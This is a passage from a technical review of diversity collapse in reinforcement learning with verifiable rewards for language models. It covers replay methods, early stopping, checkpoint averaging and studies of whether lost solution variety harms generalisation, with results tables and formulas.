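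Giving B extra credit can still help if the policy gets better at B with practice, or if B solves problems that A can't. A team can check both by logging each strategy's success rate during training. If B's rate stays low and it solves nothing that A misses, the extra credit increases variety but lowers accuracy.

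## Keeping solutions already found: replay, early stopping and checkpoint mixing

Extra credit for rare solutions helps only while they still appear in the rollouts, and they can disappear quickly. In a small simulation by Li, Galhotra and Cardie, a policy chose among 300 possible answers, some of which belonged to one of two equally rewarded methods. In 92% of 900 runs, one method became so rare within 1,000 steps that a group of rollouts would contain it less than once on average. It rose back above that level within the next 200 steps in only 2.6% of those runs.

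It therefore makes sense to protect a solution before the policy stops sampling it. A team can store solutions and train on them again, stop training on problems the policy already solves, or average the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint.

### Replaying one example of each mode

d'Aliberti and colleagues add replay to two existing algorithms. Re:Dr is Dr. GRPO with replay, and Re:Max is MaxRL with replay. Each training step works as follows:

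1. Sample 16 rollouts for a problem. The verifier marks them and identifies the solution mode of each correct one.
2. Compute the usual Dr. GRPO or MaxRL advantages.
3. If a mode is new for this problem, store one example of it. The store holds up to 16 modes per problem and never drops any.
4. Move to the next problem in a fixed rotation that has stored examples, and compute a replay loss on all of them.
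5. Update the policy on the ordinary loss and the replay loss together.

If the store holds $k$ examples for problem $x$, one for each mode, and example $e_j$ has $T_j$ tokens, the replay loss is

$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{T_j}\log \pi_\theta(e_j \mid x)$$

Each mode counts equally, whether training found it once or a thousand times. The stored examples are not added to the group of fresh rollouts, so they don't affect its rewards or advantages. The replay loss has a small weight of about 0.006, a tenth of what Dr. GRPO gives the only correct rollout in a group of 16.

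In a simplified policy with one logit per mode, replay changes the logit of stored mode $b$ by the replay weight times $1/k - p_b$, where $p_b$ is the mode's current probability. The change doesn't shrink to zero as the mode becomes rare. Suppose a policy is 99% accurate but gives one of its two stored answers only 0.1% of the time. Ordinary training raises that answer's logit by about 0.00001 per unit of learning rate, while replay raises it by about 0.003, 300 times as much.

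d'Aliberti and colleagues also prove that replay keeps every mode in a fixed store above some minimum probability. With two modes and the weight above, however, the minimum in the proof is less than $10^{-139}$. The steady push on rare modes is a better reason to expect replay to work.

### Results on ModeBench

The main experiment covered three models and all five Level 1 domains of ModeBench, with five seeds for each setting. The table shows the average gain from adding replay:

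| Model | Re:Dr over Dr. GRPO, pass@8 | PCMD | Re:Max over MaxRL, pass@8 | PCMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +33.7 points | +0.294 | +30.7 points | +0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44.2 points | +0.271 | +13.3 points | +0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +27.9 points | +0.134 | +15.4 points | +0.088 |

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Re:Max had a 90% higher pass@8 than Dr. GRPO and 1.9 times as many effective modes. That comparison also includes the effect of switching from Dr. GRPO to MaxRL, so the table gives a better estimate of replay's own effect.

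Weak baselines make some of these gains look larger. With the smallest model in Python, only 1.5% of Dr. GRPO's groups contained both right and wrong answers, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from and ended up repeating a single answer to each problem. But replay also helped where ordinary training was working. In the six of 15 model-domain combinations where the model could solve some problems from the start and at least 10% of groups gave a learning signal, Re:Dr raised pass@8 by an average of 24.7 points and PCMD by 0.136. Dr. GRPO still trailed Re:Dr when given 50% more rollouts, whether they went to longer training or larger groups.

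Results at 7 billion parameters were mixed, with one run per domain. On MathIR, MaxRL's accuracy fell to zero, while Re:Max finished with a pass@8 of 74.4% but almost no variety (PCMD 0.017). On PantryPlan, the two methods finished with nearly the same pass@8, but Re:Max had slightly lower PCMD.

The measured overhead was small. Re:Dr runs took 1.1% longer than control runs, and the largest store took up 444 kB. However, the control runs also scored the stored examples, so the overhead compared with plain Dr. GRPO is probably higher.

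### Is it the replay or the balance?

The team tested a version of Re:Dr that stores only the first mode it finds for each problem, to separate the effect of rehearsing a success from that of balancing several modes. Across the five domains, pass@8 was 44.4% with Dr. GRPO, 70.7% with one stored mode and 79.6% with full Re:Dr. PCMD was 0.004, 0.218 and 0.372, respectively. Rehearsing a single success therefore accounts for about three quarters of the gain in accuracy and more than half of the gain in diversity.

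Another test kept every mode but replayed each in proportion to how often training had found it. If training has found mode A 90 times and mode B 10 times, frequency weighting gives A 90% of the replay, while equal weighting gives each mode half. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, equal weighting produced 0.32 more modes per eight answers. The average difference in pass@8 was one point, but the 95% interval ran from −12 to +14, so the test can't rule out a large effect on accuracy in either direction.

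A KL penalty can work better than replay when the base model is already diverse. On PantryPlan, a strong penalty ($\beta = 0.3$) gave a PCMD of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 82.5%, compared with 0.56 and 79.7% for Re:Dr. On MathIR, however, the same penalty held pass@8 to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for Re:Dr.

### Taking an option away

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested whether the extra modes are useful when a task changes. They removed one option, such as a colour, an arithmetic operation or an ingredient, so that at least one known solution stopped working and at least one remained valid. They then checked whether any of the model's earlier answers still worked. Comparing sets of four correct answers limits the effect of differences in accuracy. The table shows how much replay raised the chance that at least one of the four survived, in percentage points:

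| Domain | One option removed, Re:Dr | Re:Max | Two options removed, Re:Dr | Re:Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph colouring | +19.7 | +11.0 | +23.7 | +12.5 |
| Countdown | +9.6 | +0.1 | +6.1 | −4.9 |
| Python factors | +7.7 | +5.7 | +10.1 | +8.2 |
| MathIR | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| PantryPlan | +9.8 | +6.6 | +7.2 | +4.9 |

MathIR barely benefited, as expected given that replay preserved little variety there. When none of the first eight answers survived, the team allowed up to eight more. Re:Dr then found a valid answer more often than Dr. GRPO in all five domains, but this test doesn't control for Re:Dr's higher accuracy.

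### What replay needs

Replay can keep only the solutions that sampling finds. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, Re:Dr stored an average of 1.2 to 6.9 modes per problem, depending on the domain. The average Python problem has far more known modes than the 16 the store can hold, and a mode found after the store is full is not replayed.

The method also needs a rule to decide when two solutions are the same. If the verifier checks only the final answer, all correct derivations count as one mode, so the store holds a single example per problem. Even a single example can help. On OlympiadBench, Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 from 62.8% to 54.6%, and Re:Dr brought it back to 62.0%. But adding replay to MaxRL made little difference on the four mathematics benchmarks tested.

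A judge model could supply the missing rule, but its mistakes would persist because the store never drops an entry. If the judge split one strategy into two modes, that strategy would get twice its share of replay for the rest of training.

### Replaying only what training has suppressed

Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), from Li, Galhotra and Cardie, works without a rule for modes. It fills its store before reinforcement learning starts:

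1. Draw 128 answers to each training problem from the base model and keep the correct ones.
2. Use embeddings to choose up to three that are far apart.
3. During training, compare each stored answer's probability under the current policy with its probability under the base model.
4. Train on the answer only if it has become less likely, and concentrate on the tokens whose probabilities have fallen most.

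For a stored answer with $T$ tokens, the average fall in log-probability and the resulting replay weight are

$$b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad g = \max(1 - e^{-b},\, 0)$$

The weight $g$ is zero if the answer is at least as likely as it was at the start, and 0.5 if its typical token has become half as likely. Because the change is averaged over tokens, the weight rises slowly for long answers, so a 200-token answer that has become ten times less likely as a whole has a weight of only 0.011.

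Li, Galhotra and Cardie trained two Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models on MATH and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 0.5B, pass@1 / pass@8 | Equation diversity | 1.5B, pass@1 / pass@8 | Equation diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 20.9% / 44.2% | 0.513 | 36.7% / 59.9% | 0.482 |
| GRPO | 24.8% / 45.4% | 0.442 | 37.9% / 60.2% | 0.401 |
| GRPO with constant replay | 21.7% / 45.3% | 0.464 | 37.6% / 59.3% | 0.439 |
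| TAR | 24.9% / 46.9% | 0.484 | 41.2% / 61.1% | 0.435 |

Constant replay held back learning but preserved some variety, slightly more than TAR at 1.5 billion parameters. TAR's lead over GRPO in pass@1 at that size is uncertain because half of it comes from four questions on AMC 2023, and pass@1 was measured from one answer per question.

There is better evidence that TAR limits forgetting, as it was designed to. A correct base-model solution counted as forgotten if training made it at least ten times less likely. By this measure, forgetting was at most 4% with TAR, even on problems outside the training set, but severe with GRPO. These measures concern particular texts and equations, so they don't directly show how many strategies survived.

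Preparing for TAR meant drawing 128 answers for each of 7,500 problems, or 960,000 in total, three to five times as many as the reinforcement learning runs themselves generated. A team can reuse the stored answers for other runs from the same base model.

### Training past the useful point

Replay counteracts the narrowing caused by training on solved problems, but another option is to train on them less. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* follows Qwen2.5-Math-7B through 20 epochs on the MATH training set, with eight rollouts per problem. By the end, the policy solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%.

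After epoch 5, accuracy on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, average pass@1 barely changed between epochs 5 and 20, going from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Training did make some new problems solvable. On three held-out benchmarks, the base model failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. The policy solved 70 of these at least once at epoch 2, but only 38 at epoch 20. At epoch 20 it also failed to solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved. Many of these changes are probably due to luck, since a single success in 256 attempts can easily fail to recur. But the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times, and luck is unlikely to explain most of those 32 losses.

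### Does one success in eight mean a problem is solved?

The study argues that most training updates can't raise pass@256 at all. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the observed success rate is 1/8, and putting that into the formula gives

$$\text{pass@}256 = 1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1 - 1.4 \times 10^{-15}$$

On this estimate, only problems with no success in eight have room to improve.

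But the observed success rate can be far from the true one. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% has a pass@256 of only 23%, yet 0.8% of its groups of eight contain at least one success. These lucky groups matter when hard problems are common. Suppose that 90% of problems have a success rate of 0.1% and the rest have a rate of 10%. Then about 16% of the problems with exactly one success in eight are hard, and the average pass@256 among all problems with one success is 88%. For a hard problem, only the lucky groups contain a correct answer to learn from, so stopping after one would be the worst time to stop.

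The study acknowledges that the opposite error is also common. A problem that the model solves in 5% of attempts has a pass@256 above 99.999%, but 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct solution.

Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. In separate policies trained only on problems with 1, 4 or 8 successes, pass@256 tended to fall further as the number of successes rose. This fits the overtraining account, but the difference could also come partly from the sign of the updates. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1, with no group average subtracted, so training on problems with no successes only made wrong answers less likely, while training on problems with eight successes only made correct answers more likely.

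### Stopping early or skipping solved problems

The simplest remedy is to use an earlier checkpoint. Another is to leave problems with many successes out of the update. The study's own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), instead gives each problem a weight based on how much pass@k could still improve. After $m$ successes in $n$ rollouts, and starting from the assumption that every success rate is equally likely, the weight is

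$$u(m) = k\,\frac{(n+1)!\,(n-m+k-1)!}{(n-m)!\,(n+k)!}$$

This is the average of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, the gain in pass@k per unit of improvement in $p$, over the success rates that fit the observation. Averaging accounts for some of the uncertainty that the simple estimate ignores. With $n = 8$ and $k = 16$, the weights are 6.0, 2.1, 0.66 and 0.19 for zero, one, two and three successes. BBG skips problems with four or more successes and keeps sampling until it has 512 problems to train on. With $k = 16$, it still trains on problems with one to three successes, which the argument about pass@256 treats as solved.

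All the trained models below used W-Reinforce, with correct answers at 30% of their normal weight. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@256:

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 64.5% / 96.2% | 28.5% / 78.5% | 24.4% / 80.9% |
| 20 epochs | 76.5% / 94.4% | 38.5% / 73.7% | 38.9% / 77.9% |
| Stop after 10 epochs | 75.6% / 96.0% | 37.3% / 74.9% | 37.6% / 78.3% |
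| Stop after 5 epochs | 74.0% / 96.6% | 36.3% / 77.4% | 36.0% / 79.4% |
| Skip problems with 6 or more successes | 73.6% / 96.0% | 37.9% / 77.2% | 35.0% / 80.8% |
| BBG | 75.6% / 96.6% | 37.1% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 81.1% |

BBG kept pass@256 at or slightly above the base model's level on all three benchmarks, but its pass@1 was 0.9 to 1.8 points lower than the full run's. On OlympiadBench, its pass@1 was 2.5 points lower than ordinary GRPO's. Stopping after five epochs lowered pass@1 by 2.2 to 2.9 points, so early stopping can reduce pass@1 more than the first run suggested. Part of that loss may come from taking a checkpoint partway through a 20-epoch schedule, before the learning rate had fallen much, so a run planned for five epochs might do better.

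Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less mean little. BBG still has to sample the problems it skips, whereas stopping after five epochs saves three quarters of the training. Because these experiments measured pass@k, they don't show whether the policy kept several strategies for the problems it could still solve.

### Averaging with an earlier checkpoint

If training has already gone too far, a team may be able to recover some variety by averaging weights:

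$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = \delta\,\theta_{\text{early}} + (1-\delta)\,\theta_{\text{late}}$$

Mixing checkpoints produces one ordinary model, which needs no extra compute to answer questions. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced the method for image classifiers and recommends a mixing weight of $\delta = 0.5$ when there is no better information.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on mathematics for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k at larger $k$ peaked early and then fell. An equal mix of the first epoch's checkpoint and a later one recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and improved pass@1. On MATH-500, the mixed Gemma model did 5–7% better than the final checkpoint when a majority vote or a reward model chose among several answers.

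They explain the result through the way errors are spread across problems. For two attempts, the relationship is exact:

$$\text{pass@}2 = 1 - (\text{mean error rate})^2 - \text{variance of the error rates}$$

If a model fails half the time on each of two problems, its pass@2 is 75%. If it fails 10% of the time on one and 90% on the other, its average error rate is the same, but its pass@2 is only 59%. Raising the temperature makes error rates more even across problems but increases the average. In one set of experiments, mixing checkpoint weights reduced both the average error rate and its variation across problems.

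GRPO also reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the mixed model than when it started from either the early or the late checkpoint. This is useful because *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that later reinforcement learning does not recover pass@k lost during fine-tuning.

There is less evidence for mixing checkpoints from within a reinforcement learning run. Zhou and Li's late-layer blend on Countdown recovered only part of the lost coverage. *Hindsight Merging* (Veselovsky, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports higher entropy and better performance from combining a fine-tuned model with an earlier checkpoint, but higher entropy doesn't establish that old strategies have returned. Since mixing requires no training, a team can try several values of $\delta$ and keep the result only if neither accuracy nor the number of strategies drops.

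### What to try first

The choice depends on what has gone wrong and on whether the team can afford another run:

| Symptom | First remedy | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass@1 has levelled off while pass@k or the number of strategies falls | Use an earlier checkpoint and shorten the next run | Perhaps a few points of pass@1 |
| The final model is too narrow and there is no budget to retrain | Average it with an early checkpoint | Storage and evaluation |
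| Fine-tuning narrowed the model before reinforcement learning | Average the fine-tuning checkpoints, then start reinforcement learning | Storage and evaluation |
| Known modes disappear and the verifier can identify them | Re:Dr or Re:Max | A small store and extra scoring |
| The base model's methods disappear and no rule for modes exists | TAR | Many base-model answers before training |
| Most updates go to solved problems while hard ones remain unsolved | Skip problems with six or more successes, then try BBG | More sampling per update and some pass@1 |

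It is worth saving checkpoints often in every case, because both early stopping and averaging depend on them. If a run has to continue to improve accuracy, replay is better than skipping solved problems when the verifier can identify modes, because skipping does not restore a method that the policy has stopped using.

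## Whether lost diversity harms generalisation

Replay, early stopping and the other remedies take extra compute or some accuracy, so they are worth using only if the lost variety would have helped later. Whether it would have helped depends on what "generalisation" means. Researchers use the word for at least four things:

| Question | Usual test |
| --- | --- |
| Is the model more accurate on new problems of the same kind? | pass@1 on held-out problems similar to the training set |
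| Is it more accurate on new kinds of problem? | pass@1 on a different task or subject |
| Does it still succeed when it has many attempts? | pass@k at a large $k$ |
| Can it solve problems that the base model could not? | Success on problems where the base model failed every attempt |

A lost method can affect these very differently. Suppose that method A solves 90% of familiar problems and method B solves 80%. On a new kind of problem, A solves 20%, B solves a different 70%, and nothing solves the rest. Compare a policy that has dropped B with one that still uses it in a tenth of its rollouts:

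| | Always A | A 90%, B 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar problems, one attempt | 90% | 89% |
| New kind of problem, one attempt | 20% | 25% |
| New kind of problem, eight attempts | 20% | 60% |

The policy that keeps B scores one point lower than the other policy on familiar problems. On the new kind, it scores 5 points higher with one attempt and 40 points higher with eight. Neither policy can solve problems that A and B cannot, so the comparison does not show whether training creates new abilities.

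A policy maximises pass@1 on a problem by always using the method that works best there. Using only one method per problem therefore doesn't harm pass@1, as long as the policy still switches methods between problems. Using the same method on every problem can lower pass@1, because another method may work better on some of them.

### Less varied, but better on new inputs

The first careful study of this question, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), predates RLVR. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on other Reddit posts and on news articles. They also tested existing models trained to follow instructions, using two sets of unfamiliar instructions, the harder of which contained requests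 with several steps. GPT-4 judged whether each output was better than a reference answer.

RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, in both tasks. Performance dropped by about the same amount for both methods when they moved from Reddit posts to news articles. On the harder instructions, it dropped much less for RLHF than for supervised fine-tuning.

Kirk and colleagues measured variety by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied on n-gram and embedding metrics, but a metric based on contradictions between outputs showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different inputs also became slightly more alike.

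A model can therefore become less varied and still do better on new inputs. Kirk and colleagues describe an inherent tension between generalisation and diversity, but their evidence is thin. They measured the loss of variety in summarisation, where RLHF's performance dropped as much as supervised fine-tuning's on unfamiliar inputs. In instruction following, RLHF held up better on the harder instructions, but initial tests found no meaningful difference in variety.

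Another result counts against a necessary trade-off between generalisation and diversity. Drawing 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score beat RLHF on news articles. The summaries chosen this way for different inputs were about as varied as the fine-tuned model's own, or more varied, by the n-gram and embedding metrics.

### Base models catch up with enough attempts

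*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began the dispute over RLVR. It compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

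Yue and colleagues also ran their own training to see how the gap develops. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@256:

| Training step | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, test problems | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
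| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

Single-answer accuracy (pass@1) on new problems rose throughout training, despite the loss at 256 attempts. But the later training helped little on new problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems and only 3.2 on the test problems, while test pass@256 fell by 4.4.

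At step 150, the base model led by less than a point at 256 attempts on Omni-MATH, and the trained model led on MATH-500. Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms, apparently at the same step, since the GRPO figures match. Three matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems. The base model's advantage in this experiment therefore came mostly from continuing RL training past step 150, which fits the account in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*.

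The trained models also solved few problems that the base models missed. On AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 questions, and its base model solved those 19 and four others. On a subset of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20 problems, including one that the starting model had missed.

### Lucky guesses and likely answers

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A model that varies its mistakes is more likely to hit the right answer by luck than one that repeats the same mistake. This could give base models an unfair advantage at large $k$.

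Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the result. They removed 12 AIME questions that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and found a similar pattern on the other 18. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of these questions. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six questions they could judge clearly, and the trained model to four of six. Base models also did better at large $k$ in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance. Luck may exaggerate the base models' lead on AIME, but it probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

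Their claim that every reasoning path in the trained models already exists in the base models has less support. They took a trained model's answers to two AIME problems, 16 for each, and found that the base model gave them high average probability per token. But averaging can hide a very unlikely token. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability) rises by only 1.4%, even though the base model would almost never write that answer. Since a language model gives nearly every text some probability, it is more useful to ask how many attempts the base model would need to produce such an answer.

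### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, disagree with Yue and colleagues, reporting that prolonged reinforcement learning can uncover strategies that base models cannot reach "even under extensive sampling". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets out a reasonable test for such claims, which is that the trained model should solve problems that the base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts. Overall pass@k isn't enough, because a model can start solving some problems and stop solving as many others.

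Longer training has limits too, and ProRL's prolonged training eventually reached a plateau. NVIDIA, which developed ProRL, later presented BroRL's larger groups as a way past it.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* tries to reconcile the two sides. Primacy bias is a tendency to keep relying on what a network learned first. The paper argues that RLVR changes a model so little that a linear approximation around the base model describes the result well:

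$$z_\theta(x) \approx z_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta z_{\theta_0}(x)^\top (\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $z$ stands for the raw token scores and $\theta_0$ for the base model's parameters. The KL divergence between the real model and this approximation was 0.04 to 0.13 for four public models trained with reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained with supervised fine-tuning. On this view, RLVR mostly adjusts how the model uses its existing features, so the model improves on problems those features already suit and progresses slowly on others.

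To test the effect of difficulty, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on easy problems, hard problems or the full MATH dataset for 512 steps. Pass@128 came out as follows:

| Training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full dataset | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

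Training on hard problems avoided most of the loss but barely improved on the base model, with a gain of only one problem on MATH-500. Extending this training to 2,048 steps lowered overall pass@128, because the model lost the ability to solve easier problems as it learned to solve new ones.

The proposed reconciliation is that the base model already solves many mathematics problems, so forgetting outweighs the gains there. On unfamiliar tasks the model has little to forget, so prolonged training can raise pass@k. This is plausible and would explain why ProRL found expansion where Yue and colleagues did not. However, the study trained language models only on mathematics, so the explanation for unfamiliar tasks depends on other groups' results and a toy experiment with handwritten digits. The study also varied problem difficulty rather than solution diversity, so it can't show that losing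 strategies caused the forgetting.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

A higher pass@1 can also come from finishing more answers within the token limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separates this effect from better reasoning in 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by comparing each with the reasoning model its training started from.

If $f$ is the share of answers that finish within the limit and $a$ is the accuracy of finished answers, pass@1 is $f \times a$. A change in pass@1 then splits into a finishing term and a reliability term:

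$$F = (f_{\text{RL}} - f_{\text{base}})\,a_{\text{RL}}, \qquad P = f_{\text{base}}\,(a_{\text{RL}} - a_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a pass@1 of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a pass@1 of 49.5%. Finishing more answers accounts for 16.5 points of the gain, and getting a larger share of finished answers right accounts for the other 3.

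Yang then separates out reach, the part that comes from problems the base model could not solve. A problem counts as unsolved if a model finishes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong. This often happens by chance, since a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all eight 43% of the time. To allow for this, Yang takes the trained model's score on problems the base model left unsolved and subtracts the base model's score on problems the trained model left unsolved.

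On physics problems, with each model at the token limit used in its training, the average gains in percentage points were:

| | Finishing | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 models whose base often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| 16 models whose base nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All 20 models | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Average reach was 0.3 points, and no model's reach exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics test sets. Yang checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, either drawing more answers or reading the existing ones. The base model had got the physics wrong in every available sample in only five of these cases.

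Most of these models had trained almost entirely on mathematics and programming-style reasoning, with little or no physics, yet single-answer accuracy on physics rose in all 16 of the second group, despite any loss of variety. Transfer between individual hard problems can be much weaker. In a small run by Yang, repeated training on 60 hard physics problems raised their success rate from 10% to 28% but did not improve results on 293 other hard problems or on a held-out set.

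The results also bear on the dispute over prolonged training. At its 8,000-token limit, the physics gain of ProRL v2, a later version of the ProRL model, came entirely from finishing its attempts. But ProRL v2 accounted for two of the five confirmed new solutions. Its reach would be 6.7 points if problems counted as unsolved by the base model when that model never succeeded but left some attempts unfinished. The conclusion about ProRL v2 therefore depends partly on whether running out of tokens counts as being unable to solve a problem.

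Eight attempts per problem are too few to detect the losses that Yue and colleagues found at 256 attempts. All the starting models had already learned long-form reasoning, so the results may not apply to training that starts from an ordinary base model.

### From puzzles to mathematics

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding unusual solutions helps on a new subject. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on worked solutions to four kinds of logic puzzle, then trained it on the same puzzles with GSPO. Neither stage included mathematics problems. They ran GSPO with and without a novelty bonus, keeping the starting model, data and number of steps the same.

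The bonus applies only to correct rollouts. For each one, the method finds the 100 tokens that the fine-tuned model considered least likely and averages their negative log-probabilities, giving a score $s$. It then compares the score with those of the other correct rollouts for the same puzzle:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R + 0.1 \times \text{clip}\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sigma},\, -2,\, 2\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Using only 100 tokens prevents the thousands of routine tokens in a long answer from drowning out the unusual choices. The comparison model stays frozen, so the definition of novelty doesn't shift during training.

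The team also trained a classifier to label each passage of reasoning by its role, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult maths problems, ordinary GSPO cut hypotheses from 2.0 to 0.6 per answer and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. The longest unbroken runs of setup, calculation and checking doubled in length. The bonus restored backtracking to its earlier level and hypotheses to about 60% of their earlier level.

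| | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | Training puzzles, average pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 0% |
| After puzzle fine-tuning | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 32.5% |
| Ordinary GSPO | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 63.8% |
| GSPO with novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 56.8% |

Ordinary GSPO removed most of the recovery moves and still raised pass@32 on hard mathematics by six points, so losing this kind of variety did not stop transfer. The novelty bonus added seven points to pass@32 but made little difference to pass@1. It raised accuracy on two of the four kinds of training puzzle and lowered it on the other two, with the worst result on Bridges, where accuracy was 46.0% instead of 79.5%.

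The seven-point gain is uncertain. The model trained with the novelty bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary model missed, and the ordinary model solved 9 that the bonus model missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The team also reports the bonus model at the checkpoint where its mathematics performance peaked, which may make it look better than it is.

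Recovery moves also do not explain most of the extra successes. On the 16 problems that only the novelty run solved, 3 of its 24 successful answers contained a recovery pattern that the team tracked, compared with 8 of 488 failures. The patterns were more common in successful answers, but the other 21 successes contained none of them. The bonus rewards any unusual text in a correct answer, whether or not the strategy is new, so it may have helped in some other way.

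### Separating cause from coincidence

In most of these studies, variety falls while something else also changes. Yue and colleagues compare shorter and longer training, which also differ in how much the model has adapted to its training problems. Yang compares released models that differ in data, algorithm and training length. The late accuracy drops in the Mesh Learning study could have several explanations besides a loss of strategies.

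Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's. This slightly improved pass@k but didn't close the gap with the base model, so low randomness at test time explains only part of the gap. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 raised pass@128, but that run was shorter and had not converged, so some of the gain may come from less training. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001, which should have kept the policy closer to the base model, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

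The puzzle study is closer to a proper test because its two runs differ only in the novelty bonus. Two experiments from earlier sections also changed variety deliberately. Fine-tuning on more varied solutions improved success over eight attempts on unfamiliar puzzles, and replaying several solution modes made it more likely that a known answer still worked after the task changed. These experiments are mainly evidence that variety helps when a model has several attempts or when a change rules out its usual solution. There is much less evidence that preserving variety improves single-answer accuracy on new kinds of problem.

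A stronger experiment would train several pairs of models to the same accuracy on familiar problems, encouraging only one model in each pair to keep different strategies. It would count strategies with a validated judge and measure pass@1 and pass@k on new kinds of problem. If the more varied models did better only at large $k$, the benefit would come from being able to try alternatives. A gain in pass@1 would suggest that they had also learned when to use each method.

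### Answer format, saturated tests and small models

Base models often fail to present an answer in the expected format. Yue and colleagues gave them no worked examples in the prompt, which kept the comparison fair but probably lowered the base models' pass@1. Some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning can therefore come from better formatting. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) found this effect in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which improved more on problems where it had often failed to give a final answer. Duan therefore excluded problems where more than a quarter of the base model's attempts had no final answer, reducing the set from 395 problems to 249.

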